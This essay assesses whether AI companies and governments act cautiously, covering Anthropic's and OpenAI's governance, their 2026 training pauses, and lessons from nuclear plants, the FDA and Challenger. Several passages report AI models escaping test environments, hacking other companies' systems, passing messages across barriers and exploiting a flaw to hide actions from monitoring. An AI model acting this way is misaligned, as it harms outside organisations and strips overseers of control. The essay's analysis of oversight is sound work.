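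The study supports the race-to-the-bottom prediction in a setting much like AI research, where skilled teams work on the same problem and being first matters. It also suggests that competition does the most harm to the most valuable projects, which would include an AI system able to build its successor. But an AI company would suffer from its own disaster, which should make it more careful than a biologist, who suffers little harm from depositing a poor protein structure. The company's mistake might also be impossible to correct, whereas another team can correct a protein structure later.

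Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) reports a more encouraging result. When US states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that made their money by selling power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes in several safety measures at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that weren't. She found that safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

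Profit can explain this. A reactor earns money only while it is running, and the faults that threaten safety often shut it down, so good maintenance benefited both the owners and the people living nearby. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly because the reactors spent less time shut down.

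An AI company is in the same position when a fault ruins its product. If a model deletes customers' files, fixing it improves both safety and profit. But the incentive disappears when a dangerous model works well for customers, or when the danger arises during training, which customers never see. The reactor owners also weren't racing to invent a new kind of reactor, and federal inspectors worked at every plant under rules that the sales didn't change. Hausman's result shows that profit-seeking owners can run a known technology safely under a strong regulator, which frontier AI doesn't yet have. Her measures also cover fairly common problems, so they can't show whether the sales changed the chance of a meltdown.

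### Corporate forms meant to protect safety

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to the certificates quoted by Willison (2026). This legal form protects directors who turn down profit for safety but does not force them to. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over the balance, so the people the purpose is meant to benefit cannot enforce it.

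Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. In 2023 the Trust could choose only one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It can now elect and remove a majority of the board, but it can't itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To slow the company down against his wishes, the Trust would have to choose directors willing to overrule or replace him.

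Those directors would face the seven co-founders, who together control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The share keeps those votes until about three years after fewer than three of the founders remain at the company. According to thezvi, the founders and employees acting together can also overrule the Trust, which he describes as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, made his name in global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

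OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but not enough support to make the decision last. In November 2023 its directors, who had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, removed him because they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares, campaigned for his return, and the directors couldn't make people stay at the company without him. He was back five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

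Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Delaware's attorney general accepted the change on condition that those directors consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. On paper, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's balancing duty. But the two boards started out with nearly the same members, so the Foundation was largely supervising itself. The rule also wouldn't stop staff and investors from rebelling as they did in 2023.

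Anthropic's seven founders are the people most likely to lead a revolt against its trustees, and they already have the votes to win one. This makes the company's structure weak if the founders want less safety than the trustees do, though it is strong against investors who want less safety than the founders. Because the structure mostly protects the founders' judgement, an assessor has to look at what the founders do.

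### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's $81 billion share offering in November 2026 gave public shareholders no way to force the company to speed up, because they can never hold more than 49.9% of the votes. The share price can still influence its managers, since a fall makes it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Each founder sold about 1.4% of a stake of roughly 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so almost all of that wealth still depends on the company's value. The founders have promised to give away 80% of it, which reduces their personal interest in the price, but a founder who wants to fund good causes also has a reason to want a larger fortune.

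There is little evidence yet of how shareholders will respond to caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day Amodei announced the delay to the next training run. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. A better test would be a delay that left Anthropic's products behind a rival's for several months.

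The listing also improved the evidence for people who distrust Anthropic's essays. To sell shares, the company had to file a registration document, Form S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and false statements in it can have legal consequences. Anthropic disclosed the delay to the pre-training run in this filing on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented the delay as an act of restraint. It also disclosed that four of its models had got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

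The list of risks fills 93 pages, but its length is weak evidence of honesty. Lawyers include every danger they can think of, because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue. The passages on how Anthropic expects to make money are more useful. Anthropic said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, although it believed the market would reward safe AI, and warned that pausing could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. On thezvi's reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, the company has told its shareholders that its success depends on a step that Amodei wants the law to slow down.

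Anthropic also warned shareholders that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The warning helps a future board defend a costly pause, because shareholders can't claim they weren't warned. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value the company less because of its public purpose. Such a discount would be a good sign, because it would mean investors expected the company to give up profit for that purpose.

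### Signs that a firm's incentives are getting worse

An assessor can learn more from changes in a company's behaviour than from its stated values. These changes would be warnings:

- The company weakens a promise just before it would have to keep it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level of risk, including detailed tests for warning signs, before it reached the third. By May 2025 it had released a third-level model without those tests, according to Obsolete. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and did define fourth-level thresholds.
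- Its caution comes to depend on what rivals do. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* draws attention to Anthropic's condition that competitors at the frontier must verifiably pause too. The condition may be sensible, but a company that applies it to every safeguard will never act first.
- Its lobbyists ask for less than its leaders do. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden some state safety rules. Two days after the full text surfaced, one of its policy staff said the company would change that part. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law.
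- Safety researchers leave and don't join a competitor. This suggests that they no longer think any of the companies is safe enough.
- The founders and employees overrule the Trust, or the directors it chose resign during a dispute over a model.
- Commitments to buy computing power grow faster than cash and revenue, so that a pause the company could once afford becomes a threat to its survival.

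## Check whether companies have slowed down and paid for safety

Investors, customers and staff give a company's managers reasons to prevent embarrassing accidents and to keep releasing models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced a series of pauses, delays and withheld models, so we can check whether either company did more for safety than those pressures explain. But a "pause" could mean stopping all training for a month or only postponing a product launch while training continues.

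### Six questions about a pause

- **Who decided?** If a government made the company stop, the pause is mostly evidence about the government.
- **What triggered it?** After a public accident, a company has to do something to reassure customers and regulators. Stopping before anything has gone wrong is better evidence of caution.
- **What did it cost?** The cost is the revenue or lead that the company would otherwise have kept. It can be much smaller than the length of the pause suggests.
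- **What kept running?** A company can stop selling a model, using it internally, or pre-training the next one. It can also stop reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Stopping one of these leaves the others free to continue.
- **Who could verify it?** Anyone can see that a model isn't on sale. Only people inside the company can see that a training run hasn't started.
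- **What ended it?** Ideally, the company met a standard it had set beforehand and someone else checked. A pause that ends when a rival releases something better was never much of a constraint.

### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic voluntarily withheld Mythos from general release from February to June 2026 because it thought the model was too dangerous. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches.

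That is a large sacrifice for a company whose lead is rarely more than a few months, but the lead Anthropic gave up was mostly commercial. It could still use Mythos in its own research while rivals caught up with the products it was selling. Withholding a model can even protect a technical lead, because rivals can't train their own models on its answers. Anthropic could also charge the selected organisations given access far more than ordinary customers. Amodei was estimating his own company's sacrifice, months later and in reply to criticism, and outsiders can confirm only that the public couldn't buy the model. The restriction wasn't fully effective either, since an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

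Fable 5, another Claude model, went offline for about 18 days in June, but this looks much less like caution on Anthropic's part. On 10 June someone posted a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safety controls) on X, and the US government treated it as a danger. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found the technique exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities. By 15 June the company had sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate with the Commerce Department.

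Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised a letter in which dozens of security executives called the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code, according to Fortune (2026). Companies also used the models to find flaws in their own software, so taking them offline had a safety downside. The government may have been right to worry, but because the suspension happened under government pressure, it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do without that pressure.

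Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with sometimes doing things he greatly appreciates at substantial cost, but finds it deeply disappointing at other times. He has also pointed out that Anthropic is sometimes forced into the right decision in ways that aren't obvious. Of the two cases, only Mythos was Anthropic's choice.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Several companies found during the summer that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic disclosed its own cases in late July. About a month later, it said it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

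The pause was narrower than that description suggests. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus says the company suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, while other training could continue. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to act, since it had just disclosed the break-ins and was preparing to sell shares.

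But Anthropic did give up some product work during the summer pause. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, pre-training researchers worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This was the best feature of the pause, because Anthropic set the condition for ending it before anyone had a reason to want it over. However, Anthropic both wrote the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them.

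Any effect on the company's overall speed was small or brief. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before.

### The six-week delay

Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident caused the delay to pre-training from November to January. He says Anthropic decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. If so, this is the only training pause of 2026 that a company chose without an accident to prompt it.

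The prospectus describes a delay of more than a month to the pre-training of a new model, and attributes it to the need to protect the model's weights and Anthropic's intellectual property from theft. Tech Trenches takes this to be the delay described in the essay, which is very likely, though the two accounts are worded differently. Only the essay gives alignment as a reason. The reason in the prospectus requires no special concern for the public, because any company would want to protect its most valuable asset, and preventing theft also preserves its lead.

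Critics also doubt that the delay can be checked. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when the run begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the model's security and alignment are good enough. The prospectus doesn't resolve the second problem, but it partly resolves the first. A false statement in it could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed.

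One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one generation of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. That is a fair point, but it relies on employees as the only check on Anthropic's claim.

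Anthropic also kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The delay could still have been real, because a model on sale in November went through pre-training long before. But these releases mean the delay cost Anthropic little or no revenue in 2026. Any lost revenue will come when the next model reaches customers later than it would have without the delay.

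The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying one run without stopping its other research. Researchers can keep improving their methods, so the run starts later but with better methods. Amodei partly concedes this in a note to his essay, where he says that smaller-scale research continues and will offset some of the delay, though by no means all of it, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

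Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low, and any forecast of this kind is shaky. His group also wants a much longer pause than Amodei does. But even if the true figure were five times higher, the delay would be worth about two weeks. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" compared with the gap between American companies. That is the right comparison for what Anthropic gives up, but the change in when dangerous systems arrive matters more for what the rest of the world gains.

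Investors did not appear to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when news of it broke, and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The purchases that index funds had to make that day could explain much of the rise. The delay had also been in the prospectus for five weeks, so attentive investors already knew about it. Amodei's call for a law that would slow rivals too was new to them, as was OpenAI's statement the same day in favour of limits. A company is worth more if its rivals may soon have to slow down, whether or not its own pause costs anything.

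### The 14-day wait

Anthropic bars a new frontier model from helping to build its successors for 14 days. In the AI Futures model, this rule delays automation more than the six-week pre-training delay does, because the wait applies to every new model and the pre-training delay happens only once. If Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the rule would push back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would push back the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

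So the 14 days aren't worthless, as Häggström suggested, provided that Anthropic keeps them when they begin to hurt. They set the company back little while people still do most of the research. They would set it back far more once a new model could do the work of hundreds of researchers, which is also when it would be most tempted to drop what Amodei calls an experiment.

A company could also easily hide breaking the rule, because safety work is exempt and the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as making models more capable. A researcher who uses the new model to make training more stable could be doing either. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei thinks an evaluator could judge which is which, but that he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days, records which jobs used the model or publishes the record. That record would take little effort to keep, so it's reasonable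 to criticize the scheme for lacking one.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It was also slowing the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

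The second pause began on about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped most internal use of them. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days later by its own count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not tell the public about the restart until 23 October.

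OpenAI's pause lasted only eleven days, but it covered more than any of Anthropic's because it stopped internal use. Internal use matters most near the brink, since it is how an unreleased model can help build its successor. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to pass messages to one another across barriers. OpenAI then patched the weaknesses and barred internet access.

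Outsiders can check some of this. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, and Brotli's developers have since published a record of the flaw and released updated versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The repairs inside OpenAI are harder to check. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, reviewed its internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore restarted training on its own judgement that its systems were safe enough.

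OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gives no figure, and 11 days is a small part of any lead measured in months. More usefully, the company says that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. In a race model, a team that can't see its rivals' precautions has to guess how far its own will set it back, and may well guess that its rivals are skimping on safety.

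On 28 September news came that OpenAI had halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The halt is a commercial sacrifice and suggests that staff objections can still stop a product. It doesn't show that they can stop development, since OpenAI resumed training its frontier models three days later.

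By early December, both companies had also published data that they would normally keep secret. OpenAI released its record of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as part of its proposal for common limits on capability. Anthropic responded with its own perplexity curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls OpenAI's article a valuable contribution and says that laboratories rarely share such data. If both companies keep publishing, outsiders may be able to see whether pre-training progress slows down after an announced delay. But the measure doesn't capture reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. It therefore wouldn't have shown OpenAI's pauses in August and September, which affected reinforcement learning.

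### Google, Meta and xAI

Google had similar accidents and responded much less visibly. It disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. It then released its four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker reports that Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google may have made changes it didn't announce, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says it does appropriate testing and works with others to establish norms, but none of this shows outsiders that the company has sacrificed anything for safety.

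Meta said in August that its Muse model had accessed the internet and hacked another company during a test, and blamed a misconfiguration. Meta has since updated its standards for training and releasing its most capable models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has said Meta delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, but has suggested that the industry as a whole needn't slow down. SpaceXAI, which makes xAI's Grok models, released a new version in August. It has announced no pause and did not answer the Associated Press's questions about safety in October, according to KSL.

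Companies that pause lose ground to rivals that carry on. Google gains on Anthropic and OpenAI every week that they spend on repairs and Google doesn't. A company already thinking of dropping a safety measure could point to Google as the reason.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had already changed its promises for a similar reason. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it pledged to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing, as it did again in June, that a pause by one developer alone could lead to "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Futurism). Anthropic also had no reason to expect a federal law that would bind its competitors.

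The new policy relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and roadmaps of its safety goals, and it separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. For each danger it covers, such as chemical and biological weapons, the February risk report describes what the models can do, what precautions the company takes and how much risk remains. Oddly for a risk assessment, it also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic being a frontier company.

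The policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in one case, when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it has used up its lead. If its lead is a month, the policy can require a delay of at most about a month. If it has no lead, the policy requires no delay, however dangerous the model is, whereas the old pledge depended only on the danger.

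The change makes sense if Anthropic is safer than its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example. Suppose that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic gets to powerful AI first and 60% of the time if someone else does. Stopping for good would then hand the race to a rival and lower the odds by 20 points. But the same figures support a shorter delay. Suppose that a delay would raise Anthropic's own odds from 80% to 85%, with a probability *p* that a rival overtakes it in the meantime. The delay is worthwhile if

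85 × (1 − *p*) + 60 × *p* > 80

which means that *p* has to be below 20%. If Anthropic trusted its rivals as much as itself, the 60 would become 80 and any delay that improved its own odds would be worthwhile. The less a company trusts its rivals, the less caution it thinks it can afford. Nearly every developer thinks that it is more responsible than the others, and a company can be sincere about this and still be wrong.

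In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) writes that Anthropic seems to be planning to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and only then to pause and use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month by then. Under this plan, Anthropic would put off almost all of its caution until its lead is most valuable to everyone else and hardest to keep.

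The August risk report shows how the new system works. Anthropic described a stronger model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. It said it was less confident about risks than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in capability. That is an unusually frank admission for a company, and withholding the model has a commercial cost. But the report didn't commit Anthropic to stop using the model internally. An AI analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) thought that carrying on internally while others slowed down would probably make Anthropic the first to reach AGI. Under a rule tied to evidence of safety, growing uncertainty would be a reason to slow down.

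Anthropic's defenders can reply that its behaviour since February has been better than its policy. In November it delayed a training run although no public commitment required it to, nine months after arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. That counts in its favour. But thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't pace its development alone, except by admitting embedded evaluators. And because the delay was voluntary, the company can end it whenever it chooses. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find that out. If Anthropic published a test and the result that would make it stop, others could hold him to this.

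### Spending on alignment

A company can pay for safety with staff, computing power or money. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic's summer reassignment involved about 150 engineers, just under 3% of the roughly 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. They went to security, reliability and privacy, so they don't count as alignment staff. The move was also temporary and ended when their teams met the criteria. The autumn moves of technical staff look more lasting and include alignment, but Anthropic hasn't said whether some of those people had already moved in the summer. Hiring also complicates the count, since within a few months the company could replace everyone it moved.

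Money is the least informative measure for Anthropic, because its cash reserves could cover almost any safety budget its researchers could usefully spend. Amodei says the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI risks, which could mean 5% or 40%. Experienced researchers and computing power are much scarcer than cash. The six-week delay would be a considerable investment if Anthropic gave the processors reserved for the delayed run to alignment research, but closer to a change of schedule if it gave them to other capabilities work.

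OpenAI's history shows why a promise of computing power needs checking. In July 2023 it set up a team to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date, to be used over four years. The pledge was weaker than it sounded because it didn't cover computing power secured later. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. The team apparently didn't get even the promised amount. Former staff and others who knew its work told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Jan Leike, who led the team with the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI had never published a schedule for delivering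 the 20%, so outsiders learned that it had fallen short only when people left.

Letting researchers speak freely is therefore part of a company's safety effort, even though it appears in no budget. In October 2026 three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Both accounts come from interested parties, and a company does need to protect its secrets, including from people who want to steal its models. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team who had recently resigned, said around the same time that he worried about letting the companies police themselves. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an OpenAI researcher who finds that the company has misdescribed a pause now has a reason to talk to a lawyer before telling anyone else.

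## Judge a government by its caution as an operator

If the public can't trust AI companies to police themselves, a government could build the most advanced systems instead. Officials have a reputation for moving slowly, which might make a government a safer leader as AI approaches dangerous capabilities. But much of that reputation comes from agencies that decide whether other people may go ahead, whereas a government leading in AI would be deciding whether its own project may.

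### Why officials hold back

Officials usually get more blame for a visible failure than for a benefit that arrives late. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people. Another year of trials would cut that chance to 2%. Waiting would lead to 1,000 deaths and prevent an average of 400 (8% of 5,000), so the public would be better off getting the drug now. But patients who die waiting rarely know that the drug would have saved them, while victims of a fault can sue and complain to Congress. An official who expects blame for all the deaths from a fault but only a tenth of the deaths from delay will weigh 400 deaths against 100 and ask for another year of trials.

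A company's shareholders tend to favor more risk than government officials do. When a mistake could be permanent, the officials' bias toward caution might be more useful.

Procedure reinforces this caution. An official can defend a bad outcome at a hearing if they followed every step, but not if they took a shortcut, however sensible. Large decisions also need several signatures. If four offices each have an independent 10% chance of objecting, there is a 34% chance that at least one will.

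### The drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the standard example, because no company can sell a new drug in the country without its approval. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for more safety data until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers the same year. Her delay did Americans very little harm, since they had other sedatives.

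In *Reputation and Power* (Princeton University Press), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a reputation for competence and vigilance has been both the main source of the FDA's power and a limit on it. He says in Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that people value the agency because they believe it has kept them safe. The agency often gets its way without acting. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that companies abandon promising compounds halfway through trials because they expect the FDA to refuse approval.

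*Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the history but finds it less useful on what motivates regulators. Fear of blame and concern for reputation are hard to tell apart, since both would make an official refuse a doubtful drug. Either could also make officials hurry once people start to complain about delay. In the late 1980s AIDS patients protested at the FDA's headquarters that slow approvals were killing them. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency committed to target dates for its decisions. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from more than two years in 1993 to a little over one in 2001.

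Carpenter traces the flaws in drug review to laws that try to balance safety against speed, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). He and two colleagues reported that year that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although the FDA disputed their data. Even a licensing agency's caution therefore depends on who is complaining and which decisions the law requires it to speed up.

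Expertise like the FDA's also takes decades to build. Jade Leung, a researcher in AI governance, argued in a 2018 talk that governments understand new technologies too poorly to handle their uncertainty well, so they either clamp down early out of fear or do too little too late. The FDA's expertise can also be lost. A former FDA employee writes in Asterisk of having lost count of the ex-colleagues who have recently left, some of them laid off. A new AI agency would start without the FDA's experience or a reputation for safety to protect.

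### How public facilities treat the rules

Governments also run power plants, hospitals and waterworks, often under the same rules as private owners. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under America's clean-air and drinking-water laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people each from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The comparison adjusts for differences such as a facility's size or water source, its earlier violations and local poverty.

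| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
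| A fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make the gaps look larger than they are. In a typical year about 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the clean-air rules, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large facility covered by the clean-air law, public ones still did worse on average, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

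They explain the gap by how hard it is for each kind of manager to comply. A private utility can usually recover the cost of new equipment from its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. Penalties also deter public bodies less. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to close the Navy. Public bodies have political allies too. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost a series of court and administrative battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

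None of these facilities was racing a rival, and many of the violations were routine, such as a missed water sample. The study can't show whether governments cause more disasters. But it doesn't support the idea that officials are naturally careful, and it suggests that government inspectors would be more lenient with a national AI project than with a company.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. NASA, the US space agency, owned the shuttle and decided when to fly it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the decision to launch almost hour by hour.

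The fault was in the joints of the two solid rocket boosters, where rubber O-rings sealed in the hot gas. Since 1982, NASA had listed these joints as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Inspectors found damaged rings in these joints after only one of the first nine flights, but after more than half of the later ones. After a ring in another booster joint failed to seal in 1985, NASA's booster office imposed a constraint meant to stop further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the office at the Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it six times in a row. The senior managers who approved the launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

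On 27 January high winds forced NASA to postpone the launch by a day, and the forecast for the next morning was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F (12°C), and that flight had the worst leak past a first ring. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, were alarmed. In a conference call that evening its vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

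NASA's managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy, by his own account, complained that such a rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision among themselves, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching.

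Lund later explained that Thiokol was used to proving to NASA that its boosters were ready. That night its engineers were instead trying to prove that a booster would fail, but they couldn't, because damaged rings had always held before.

All the usual reasons for official caution were present. NASA held the reviews its rules required. Hardy's remark gave Thiokol something close to a veto, but the company backed down to please a major customer. NASA's launch director could also have stopped the countdown, and later said he would have if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. Late that night Mulloy phoned the shuttle programme's manager about the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Fear of blame was present too. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, said he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry, but his superior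 signed the recommendation to launch.

NASA also employed people whose job was to object, but nobody invited them to the call. At Marshall, the head of quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. The Rogers Commission found that the chief engineer at headquarters had 20 staff to oversee safety across the agency. Only two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

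The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose book on the launch decision is the main subject of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan argues that each time the shuttle landed safely with damaged rings, engineers and managers came to see that much damage as normal and judged the next flight by the new standard. She calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, nobody knowingly gambled with the crew. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, reports a harsher verdict from the Rogers Commission, that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

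Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems, objects that Vaughan gives too much weight to culture and too little to power. The night before the Challenger launch supports him, because the engineers no longer treated the risk as normal and their managers overruled them. Vaughan's account fits the earlier years better. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying with imperfect joints in ordinary weather. An AI project could come to accept risk in the same way if its agents kept escaping from their test environments without doing much harm.

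The accident did make NASA stop flying the shuttle for 32 months, far longer than OpenAI's 11-day pause or Anthropic's six-week delay. A government agency can survive a stop that long because it has no shareholders and Congress keeps paying its staff. But NASA stopped only after the disaster, and an AI project that lost control of its systems might not get another chance.

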